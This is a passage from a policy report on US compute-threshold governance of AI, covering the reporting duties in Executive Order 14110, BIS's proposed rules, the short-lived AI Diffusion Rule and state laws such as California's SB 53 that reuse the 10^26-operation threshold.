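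Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

The model duties applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop one. The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to be. A company can't know whether a model will meet this definition before training it, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which would apply until the Commerce Department replaced them. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits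 per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

The cluster threshold equals about 50,500 H100s running at top speed. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, or in about five weeks at a third of top speed. So owners had to report clusters roughly large enough to finish a reportable training run within weeks. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Twenty H100s, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford, could reach it in a month at top speed.

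In theory, the cluster definition was easy to get around. Someone with 60,000 H100s could have put half of them in a second building, and neither half would have counted. Slower links between machines would also have put a cluster outside the definition, but would have reduced its performance somewhat.

### The Defense Production Act

A president needs a law to impose a new duty on private companies. For section 4.2, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer American industry for national defence. The Act allows the president to require reports, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony, as needed to administer it. These powers also cover studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence, and BIS has long used them to survey industries about matters such as production, employment and supply chains.

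Critics thought Biden had stretched the law, which Congress had passed so that presidents could make sure the country was able to produce what its armed forces needed. They saw using it to collect safety test results for commercial chatbots as regulation that Congress had not voted for. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, contrasts the Act's Cold War purpose with the concerns it attributes to the order, including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs.

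BIS explained its reasons for the reporting requirement in a September notice (Federal Register, 2024). It said the military already used AI in aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so the government needed to know who could build advanced models and whether it should encourage more of them. BIS also had reason to ask about testing and security, because an unreliable model might cause accidents in military equipment and an enemy might disable or manipulate an insecure one. The argument is strongest for a survey of who has what, which resembles BIS's earlier work. It is weaker for a permanent duty to report on a model's capacity for self-replication, although the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. The order was revoked before anyone had to settle whether the Act could support such a duty.

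BIS used only the Act's power to ask questions. The Act also included a right to inspect premises, which on its face could have let inspectors into data centres.

### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS issued its first survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models had to respond. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement on 29 January in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

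A single survey goes out of date quickly, so in September 2024 BIS proposed regular reporting. Each quarter, any American company or person, and anyone located in the United States, would email BIS if they had passed a threshold or planned to pass one in the next six months. BIS would then send questions covering the subjects listed in the order. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

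BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large technology companies, were above the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use.

The proposal also revised the order's definitions. It raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower links, and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre. It specified that a chip's speed should be counted without "sparsity", a technique of skipping multiplications by zero that can double the advertised figure. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without that note, a company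 could have counted the step as one and reported half the total. These details are small, but any later rule that counts operations has to settle them.

BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The reporting duty applied to any single "training run" above 10^26 operations, but BIS did not specify whether several runs on the same model would be added together. BIS left biological models out of the quarterly schedule and planned to cover them in a separate survey.

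Under the proposal, BIS officials could send back an incomplete report, but they had no procedure for checking whether a report's answers were true.

### Foreign customers of cloud companies

A foreign developer can rent time on American chips over the internet instead of buying chips. Section 4.2 therefore also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies. Whenever a foreign customer used more than 10^26 operations to train a model on a cluster above the hardware threshold, the American provider would have to report the customer's identity and the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, verify their customers' identities, and keep records of each customer's name, address, payment methods and IP addresses.

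The cloud provisions had a different legal basis. A White House notice to Congress tied them to a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which President Obama had declared in 2015. Such a declaration gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions. The requirement to identify foreign customers also predated Biden's order, since President Trump had ordered it in Executive Order 13984 on the last full day of his first term.

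The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. The draft carried out both the 2021 order and parts of Biden's order, as the law firm Akin explains in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Comments closed on 29 April, and many were hostile. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "fatal flaws" and of harm to users' privacy around the world. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was milder. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) agrees that foreign hackers should not exploit American clouds, but argues that the proposal would be ineffective.

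BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn either proposal, though an agency can stop working on a proposal without withdrawing it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the quarterly reporting rule as unfinished in November 2024. The order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

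The cloud proposal kept more of its legal basis. Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order, and in March 2025 he told Congress that the emergency of 2015 remained in effect. BIS could therefore still require cloud companies to identify foreign customers, although the specific duty to report large training runs came from Biden's order. When BIS acted on remote use of chips in November 2026, it used export control law instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement aimed at data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

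### Reporting as a first step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the reports as a way to support the defence industry. In its announcement, it called the information vital for ensuring that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse. The argument that reporting could lead to verification rests more on what the reports would have contained than on BIS's stated reasons for them.

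A list of clusters with their locations and capacities is the start of a registry. Six months' notice of a training run would give inspectors time to arrive before it began. With at most 15 companies, a small office could get to know all of them.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a developer can estimate the computation for a training run before starting it, and an outsider with access can check the figure afterwards. Few other properties of a model allow both. The article treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination. On this view, the reports were meant to start a process, so it matters less that they contained little.

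Cluster reports could also have provided a crude check on the training reports, because a cluster's capacity multiplied by time gives the most computation it could have done. But a cluster exactly at the threshold could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in a quarter, enough for nearly eight reportable runs. The check would therefore have been unlikely to reveal a single run that a company hid among its ordinary work.

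The cluster list would also have left out the smaller sites that satellites miss, where a verifier most needs help. Satellites can already pick out sites of about 10,000 H100s, a fifth of the reporting threshold. The government would still have learned who owned the largest sites and exactly what was in them, which is useful. The more valuable information was about planned runs, the protection of weights and the results of safety tests, which outsiders can't see.

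### The objections

A fixed threshold on training compute becomes outdated as developers use more computation and algorithms improve. Developers increased the computation behind notable models four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to May 2024, so a threshold that almost no model exceeds one year will cover many a few years later. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed for a given ability every nine months, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take about 6 × 10^24 by December 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold would then apply to companies doing routine work and miss dangerous models trained with less computation.

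The order anticipated this and told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. In September 2024 BIS kept the 10^26 threshold and asked for comments on it, which was reasonable when hardly any model exceeded it. We can't know whether BIS would have kept up later.

No amount of computation marks the point where danger begins. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. Either way, a regulator can't infer a model's abilities from its training total. People also disagree about what the total should include. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They leave out test runs and later improvements,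 while the EU's law counts everything up to deployment. Once a model has millions of users, running it can take far more computation than training it did, and a training threshold doesn't count any of that.

These objections weaken the case for using a threshold to measure risk. They matter less when the threshold is used as a filter, provided that somebody examines the models it selects and revises the number. The lack of any checking was therefore the more serious fault in the American rule. A company could have reported 9 × 10^25 for a run that took 2 × 10^26, and BIS would have had nothing to compare the figure with. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, recommends a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties to report to BIS themselves. This partial remedy would have been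 much cheaper than inspections and would have given officials a second source, but an employee would have had to notice a false report and be willing to take a risk by disclosing it.

Others objected to the burden of reporting. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argues that open-source projects, with informal contributors in several countries, are not equipped to track a model's ownership and security. Asking who possesses a model's weights does make little sense once anyone can download them. But no informal project was near 10^26 operations in 2024, so the threshold already addressed most of this objection.

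### The end of the duty

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order listed as item (ggg). The introduction criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but does not mention AI.

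An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, under powers that come from the Constitution or Congress. The next president has the same powers and can reverse the instruction without a vote in Congress, notice or a stated reason. The Defense Production Act allows but does not require a president to collect information about industry. The revocation therefore broke no law and did not involve Congress.

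A final regulation would have been a little harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and consider comments on it. BIS ran out of time to finish one. It had spent more than ten months drafting its proposal, and comments closed 101 days before Trump took office. Even a finished rule would probably not have protected the duty for long. On 23 January Trump signed another order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American AI dominance. Where that would take time, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed. Lawyers could not immediately tell which agency actions would survive, and the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains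 Uncertain* (2025) described the effect as still under assessment.

The reporting duty seems to have been revoked mainly because Biden had put it in the same order as civil rights and labour policy, so repealing the order cancelled all of them. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. It attacked the whole order, most of which had nothing to do with computing power. Reports from fifteen companies were unlikely to have caused the backlash. This weakens the case that the revocation shows crowding out, with a weak rule provoking the reaction that removed it.

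Emissions reporting in Australia continued after the carbon price ended because it had its own law and any government needed the figures. American compute reporting had neither a law of its own nor another programme that depended on it.

### What remained

Trump's revocation order left the legal authority intact. It stated that it did not impair any power that the law gives to an agency, so BIS could still send out another survey under the Act. But this is a poor example of carry-over, because BIS had the power before Biden's order and used it for other industries. The episode added a worked example of how to apply it to AI. A president can use the Act for more than reporting, and it returned to AI policy in February 2026 as part of a Pentagon ultimatum to the AI company Anthropic, which Grantham-Philips (2026) covers in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic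 ultimatum*.

BIS also had the answers to its January 2024 survey. The Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides secrecy would harm national defence, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were or whether anyone still uses them. At best they describe a few companies at one moment, before most developers had trained a model with anything near 10^26 operations. Europe's emissions records were valuable because they were independently verified and repeated every year, and the survey was neither. The quarterly reports that might have given inspectors a baseline never began.

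The staff who remained had mostly learned to test models' abilities, which is different work from auditing a cluster. Soon after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Biden, NIST had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not depend on section 4.2. CAISI is therefore better evidence for Leicht's view that institutes can build expertise without much resistance than for the usefulness of reporting rules.

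Any habits the reporting duty created inside companies are hard to separate from ordinary business. A developer has to estimate a training run's computation to budget for it, and would keep security records for its own protection. The survey may have taught a few legal departments how to present these figures to the government, but a regulator starting again would still have to write the instructions.

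The most visible remnant of the order is its threshold of 10^26 operations, which legislators copied into other laws. The definition was published, so unlike a confidential survey, it was still available to anyone after the order was revoked. The proposed rule's refinements, on sparsity and on counting operations, are just as easy to copy.

The federal government later sought early information about AI models again, but without a compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the one Trump had revoked. Participation is voluntary, and a classified test of a model's hacking ability decides which models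 are covered. The test is a better measure of danger than training compute, and it doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. But it works only once a model exists, so it gives the government no notice of planned runs and no list of clusters. In October 2026 the administration had still not published its framework for the reviews, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and outsiders did not know which models it covered. By contrast, anyone could read the thresholds in Biden's order and work out whether a company was above them.

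## The AI Diffusion Rule, issued and dropped (January to May 2025)

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had restricted chip sales to China and a limited set of other countries, but this rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions for buyers the US government trusted. It also offered foreign data-centre operators more chips if they accepted audits, regular reports and inspections, which brought it closer to a verification regime than any earlier American rule on computing power. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

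### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some less powerful chips that fit a lot of processing into a small area. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times that threshold.

The most favoured group was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could buy unlimited chips after signing a certificate promising not to pass them to companies from outside the group or rent an outsider enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations.

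At the other extreme, the rule kept the existing near-ban on sales to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran.

All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Saudi Arabia, fell into a middle group, and most of the rule's provisions concerned them. Buyers there could get chips by several routes, each with its own limit. BIS set the limits in TPP, which can be converted to a number of H100s by dividing by 15,832.

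| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
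| Approved national operator, per company per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of orders were small, and these did not count towards the country cap. This made buying easy for universities and hospitals, but it also meant that thirty unrelated buyers could together have imported 807 million TPP in a single year, more than the country cap allowed in three years.

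The cap on each country's ordinary allowance equals about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, almost exactly the size at which Biden's 2023 order had told companies to report a single cluster. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved, about 16,600 if each were three times as powerful as the H100.

Approved operators could have far more. BIS set their limits so that the largest cluster any one of them could build in a country would stay about 12 months behind what BIS expected the most advanced training to need. Companies from the allied group could also seek "universal" status, a single approval for data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies with this status could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it, and American companies had to keep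 at least half in the United States. A cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put at most 70,000 of them in India.

### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to send certain model weights abroad, which no American export control had done before. The requirement covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's ability and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Companies based in the allied group could still store such weights in most countries if the site met the rule's security standards. BIS would normally refuse licences to everyone else.

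The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. This partly answers the complaint that fixed thresholds go out of date, although somebody has to judge how much computation matching would take. Exporters could make that judgement about their own models or rely on an opinion from the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

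The control extended to the weights of models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips covered by American export law.

### What a Portuguese operator would have had to report and prove

A Portuguese company that wanted to install 70,000 H100s in Lisbon during 2025 would have needed to become an approved national operator. Ordinary licences would not have been enough, because the chips' combined TPP is about 1.11 billion, more than Portugal's whole allowance for three years. The limit for an approved national operator reached 1.27 billion in the third quarter of 2025. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the conditions.

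In its application, the company would have had to list its current and potential customers, describe any dealings with Chinese government or military bodies, and give BIS a plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of the building. It would also have had to explain how it could verify that the chips were still in Portugal. BIS suggested using ping times, the delay in signals exchanged with secure servers nearby. The company would have had to report any Chinese shareholder or lender. The rule exempted very small holdings, but only in companies whose shares traded mainly on a stock exchange in the allied group, so a company listed only in Lisbon would have had to report even those.

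The company could not have qualified by itself. One paragraph of the rule made approval conditional on an arrangement between the US government and the company's government, but another provided only that the two governments "may" seek assurances before approval. If either government later ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status.

The rule required the data center to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, by 15 January 2026. An outside assessor that had already certified a cloud service at that level had to attest to this every year. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. The company had to install a means of detecting tampering with the chips, and it could not give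 unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

Once the chips arrived, the company would have had to report to BIS four times a year. The January and July reports would have listed the chips received, with dates, and current customers. The February and August reports would have accounted for the chips of the company and its parent and subsidiary companies, including any lost, broken, moved or sold. Read literally, one item in the February and August reports seems to cover only chips installed in the allied group, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. The company would also have had to keep records for five years and let BIS officials review them on site.

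Finally, the company had to promise not to use the chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without permission. It could run finished models for customers.

### Verification and sales limits

The conditions for approved operators included much of what a verification regime would need. BIS would have had the addresses of approved sites, and universal operators had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new one. Independent assessors would have visited each year, as accredited verifiers did under the EU's carbon market. Operators outside the allied group had to be able to show that their chips had not left the country. The companies accepted these checks in exchange for something they wanted, as Iran did when it admitted inspectors.

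The rule's most valuable result might have been a list of the chips held by American companies. The limits on universal operators were percentages of all the chips they owned, so BIS could not have enforced them without knowing the total, including chips inside the United States. Operators had to report on all their facilities in the allied group, which under the rule included the United States. If the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power had all taken universal status, BIS would have received an account of most AI chips twice a year, without a law requiring a registry.

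The country caps needed none of this. BIS planned to add up the licences it had issued for each country and stop issuing them when the total reached the limit. The caps would have restricted sales, but no one would have learned from them where the chips were a year later. The small-order exception was an even weaker source of information because it relied on a statement the buyer signed.

BIS also could not have confirmed what the chips were doing. Even an accurate chip count would not have revealed a forbidden training run, and the Lisbon data centre could have performed 10^26 operations in less than nine days at top speed. Operators had to keep logs of how customers used their systems, but the rule gave no way to check these logs against the work the chips had done, such as rerunning a sample of jobs on a trusted computer.

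### The backlash

Nvidia attacked the rule in the month it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for external affairs, predicted that the rule would "squander America's hard-won technological advantage" without reducing any threat. *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published by the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, lists Microsoft and Oracle among the other companies that objected. They argued that under the limits they would lose customers in countries the United States had no reason to fear, and that the limits would not stop its adversaries from advancing.

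Governments in the middle group resented the ranking. The rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members out of the allied group, including Austria and Portugal, which is also in NATO, and treated them less favourably than Spain or Germany. A company in Lisbon would have faced caps and audits that a competitor in Madrid would not have, although the EU is meant to be a single market.

In April seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, they argued that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to cheap Chinese ones or develop their own. The new administration agreed with most of this. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, later called the rule "divorced from commercial reality", and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, complained that it had turned "diffusion"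 into a bad word.

BIS's ability to run such a system was also in doubt. The United States Studies Centre found that the average licence processing time had risen to 38 days in 2023 while staff numbers had barely grown. BIS expected the rule to bring only about 800 extra submissions, too few to exceed the paperwork burden already approved. That estimate doesn't include the main expense, which was rebuilding data centres to a government security standard and paying assessors, nor does it cover the time BIS would have needed to read the chip accounts and visit the sites.

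### The defenders' case

The argument for a worldwide rule starts with smuggling. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not buy at home. If the rule covers only some destinations, buyers can always go through another country. Requiring a licence for every destination lets the government see where chips go and who uses them, and BIS cited this visibility as one reason for the worldwide requirement.

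Defenders of the rule also thought that moving frontier training to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which had the money and energy to attract the largest data centres, would expose it to theft. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, told the United States Studies Centre that the Biden administration had judged AI applications to be as sensitive as nuclear weapons. A global licence looks proportionate if one accepts that judgement, but otherwise looks like an attempt to ration an ordinary industrial product.

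Defenders of the rule answered the charge of overreach by saying that it left most trade alone. Companies from allied countries needed no licence, nor did small buyers elsewhere. Anyone outside the embargoed countries could rent computing power to run finished models, and customers everywhere could still use American models over the internet. The White House added that officials had consulted companies, foreign allies and members of both parties for ten months. It also described the small-order exception as an improvement on the existing system.

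The last claim was true only for some countries. Saudi buyers already needed a licence for advanced chips, so the exception made small purchases easier for them. Portuguese buyers generally had not needed one, so the rule added a form to sign and a cap.

The senators' point about Chinese substitutes was harder to answer, because it depended on how many good chips Chinese companies could make and export. If they could make few, customers in the middle group would have had no real alternative, and the offer of more chips for more disclosure would have been strong. If Chinese supply grew, each refusal would have sent a buyer to a seller that didn't require any accounting of chips. The rule's limits ran to the end of 2027, so BIS was in effect betting that Chinese chips would stay scarce for nearly three years.

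Some people who accepted the rule's aims wanted to change it. Proposals from the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two American think tanks, included admitting more countries to the allied group, publishing the conditions for joining it, and letting trusted companies place more chips in each country. These changes would have addressed much of the allies' complaint while keeping the approved-operator system.

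### How BIS dropped the rule

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency considers public comments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows this by exempting export rules from the usual duty to consult first. The Diffusion Rule was therefore law when Trump took office, while BIS's reporting rule for AI developers, which had stalled in the slower process of consulting first, was still a proposal.

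But BIS had postponed most of the obligations for 120 days after publication on 15 January, to give companies time to learn the rule and comment on it. The delay was reasonable for a regulation this complicated, but it also let the new administration stop the rule before it bound anyone. DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025) had warned clients in January of the rule's "uncertain future", though it said that keeping frontier AI from adversaries might be common ground between the two administrations.

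On 13 May BIS declared the rule rescinded, and Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that this followed a week of promises to change the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. The comment period still had two days to run, and the docket (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 comments by then.

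BIS announced the change in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation. It promised a formal notice and a replacement but gave no date for either. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that the text of the export regulations had not changed. Once the compliance date passed on 15 May, a company that shipped a large order to Portugal without a licence would have been breaking a rule that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce.

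Non-enforcement took less work than repeal and could start the same day. It also let the administration end the old policy before deciding what should replace it.

### The guidance issued in its place

BIS published three documents with the announcement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises them.

A policy statement covered the training of AI models for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Selling chips or providing services, including cloud computing, for such training may require a licence if the seller knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that does such training could also be added to the Entity List, the American export blacklist, even if it has broken no rule.

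Guidance on smuggling listed warning signs and recommended that sellers check new customers, especially those outside a group of close partners. It suggested questions for sellers to ask and treated a customer's refusal to answer as a possible warning sign.

In the remaining document, BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had been made in violation of American controls, so anyone using them might be breaking the law too. The first announcement said that using them "anywhere in the world" would violate export controls. China accused Washington of undermining the trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva, and within days the Commerce Department had reworded the announcement to refer to risks instead. The warning bears on the senators' argument because it discouraged buyers from turning to Chinese chips, as critics of the Diffusion Rule had feared they would.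 But its quick revision showed that the United States would find it hard to close off that alternative while bargaining with China over tariffs.

Lawyers differed on how much the guidance changed. Jenner & Block considered it largely a restatement of existing policy. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* stressed both the extra checks expected of sellers and the new freedom to work with countries the rule would have limited. Both views can be right, because the guidance set out new, detailed expectations under existing legal duties.

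Verification depends on who ends up with the information. Companies would have sent the government chip counts, customer lists and auditors' findings under the Diffusion Rule. Under the guidance, a company asks its customer some questions and keeps the answers, which BIS learns only if it investigates.

### What was lost

The rule produced hardly anything physical. There is no public sign that any operator won approval under the new categories, or that any government signed an arrangement to raise its cap. The rule's list of countries that had given assurances was blank at publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes a dashboard meant to track each country's use of its allowance. The dashboard lists its last update as 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

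Companies could have moved sooner, because the licence exceptions and approvals were available from the first day, but they had good reasons to wait. An operator that started hiring guards and assessors in February would have been spending money on the assumption that a hostile administration would keep its predecessor's rule, and the security standards were not due until January 2026. Some firms probably did legal and planning work that never became public, and the big American cloud companies already ran services to FedRAMP High for government customers, but none of this amounts to a system that a later rule could take over.

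BIS had created the approved data-centre programme in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule split it into national and universal versions, so the basic idea of more chips for accredited sites did not depend on the rule. But dropping the rule limited the programme's scale, because the rule's caps would have pushed large operators to seek approval. With no caps, a Portuguese company could buy 70,000 chips without letting anyone inspect its data centre.

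The Diffusion Rule is better evidence of crowding out than the reporting duty, which Trump cancelled along with dozens of unrelated Biden policies. The rule drew its own opposition from Nvidia, the cloud companies, several allied governments and a group of senators. They argued mostly about lost sales and the ranking of allies, and hardly at all about counting chips. But the counting was in the same regulation as the caps, and BIS stopped enforcing all of it at once.

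How much lasting harm this did is less certain. Kessler and Sacks had publicly condemned the rule, so it would be awkward for them to propose anything similar. But the guidance kept the aim of stopping diversion to China, and BIS had promised a replacement, so worldwide chip controls were still politically possible. The most definite harm was the lack of records, because chips kept shipping to countries like Portugal without licences and BIS received no chip accounts showing where they ended up.

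## Compute thresholds in state laws and in bills before Congress (2025 and 2026)

Legislators began copying the threshold in Biden's order almost a year before Trump revoked the order. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that use the same threshold to determine which companies must publish safety documents. The two main House proposals of 2026 also use it.

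| Measure | Training compute | Further test of size | Outside audits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | over 10^26 | training cost over $100 million | required | vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | over 10^26 | revenue over $500 million for the main duties | optional | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10^26 | as in SB 53 | optional | signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
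| Illinois SB 315 | over 10^26 | as in SB 53 | required | enacted 2026 |
| EU AI Act | over 10^25 | none | expected under a voluntary code | duties apply since August 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | over 10^26 | revenue over $50 million, or $500 million for the main duties | required | draft, superseded in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | over 10^26 | revenue and spending on AI for the main duties | required | sent to House committees in July 2026 |

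### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of them. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. The federal proposal for cloud companies included a similar requirement, but only for foreign customers.

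This bill was unusually strict. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the EU's legislators never considered putting duties on compute providers or requiring a shutdown switch.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. People who worry about crowding out make the same argument, but usually to support something stronger. Newsom instead commissioned a report from academics, who recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers in June 2025.

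### The laws that passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the threshold but dropped the shutdown requirement and every duty on cluster owners. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Under SB 53, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each model when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as outcomes that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

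A company can comply with SB 53 without revealing much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose bare framework satisfies the law but describes the company's precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cost test like SB 1047's and a separate category for "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. CSIS suspects that legislators added the category because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December replaced both with SB 53's definitions, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also lets the state's financial regulator write detailed rules.

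Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside audits. Legislators in California and New York had included outside evaluation in their bills but removed it under pressure from industry.

The threshold limits these laws to a few models. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI that found three models above 10^26 operations, from two developers, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number is probably higher, because companies rarely publish training totals for their newest models. None of the state laws gives officials a routine way to check a company's own count of its training operations.

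### Europe's lower number

EU negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order. CSIS says they used the order's threshold as a benchmark, but they set theirs ten times lower. By most estimates, the most advanced models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, were already above 10^25, so the European rule covered existing products, not only future ones as the American rule did.

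Developers above the EU threshold must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the EU's AI Office can also designate models below it. An early version of California's SB 53 had a weaker provision, which told the attorney general to report on dangerous smaller developers but required the legislature to pass another law to cover them. The final version omitted this provision.

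### Whether the American number is carry-over

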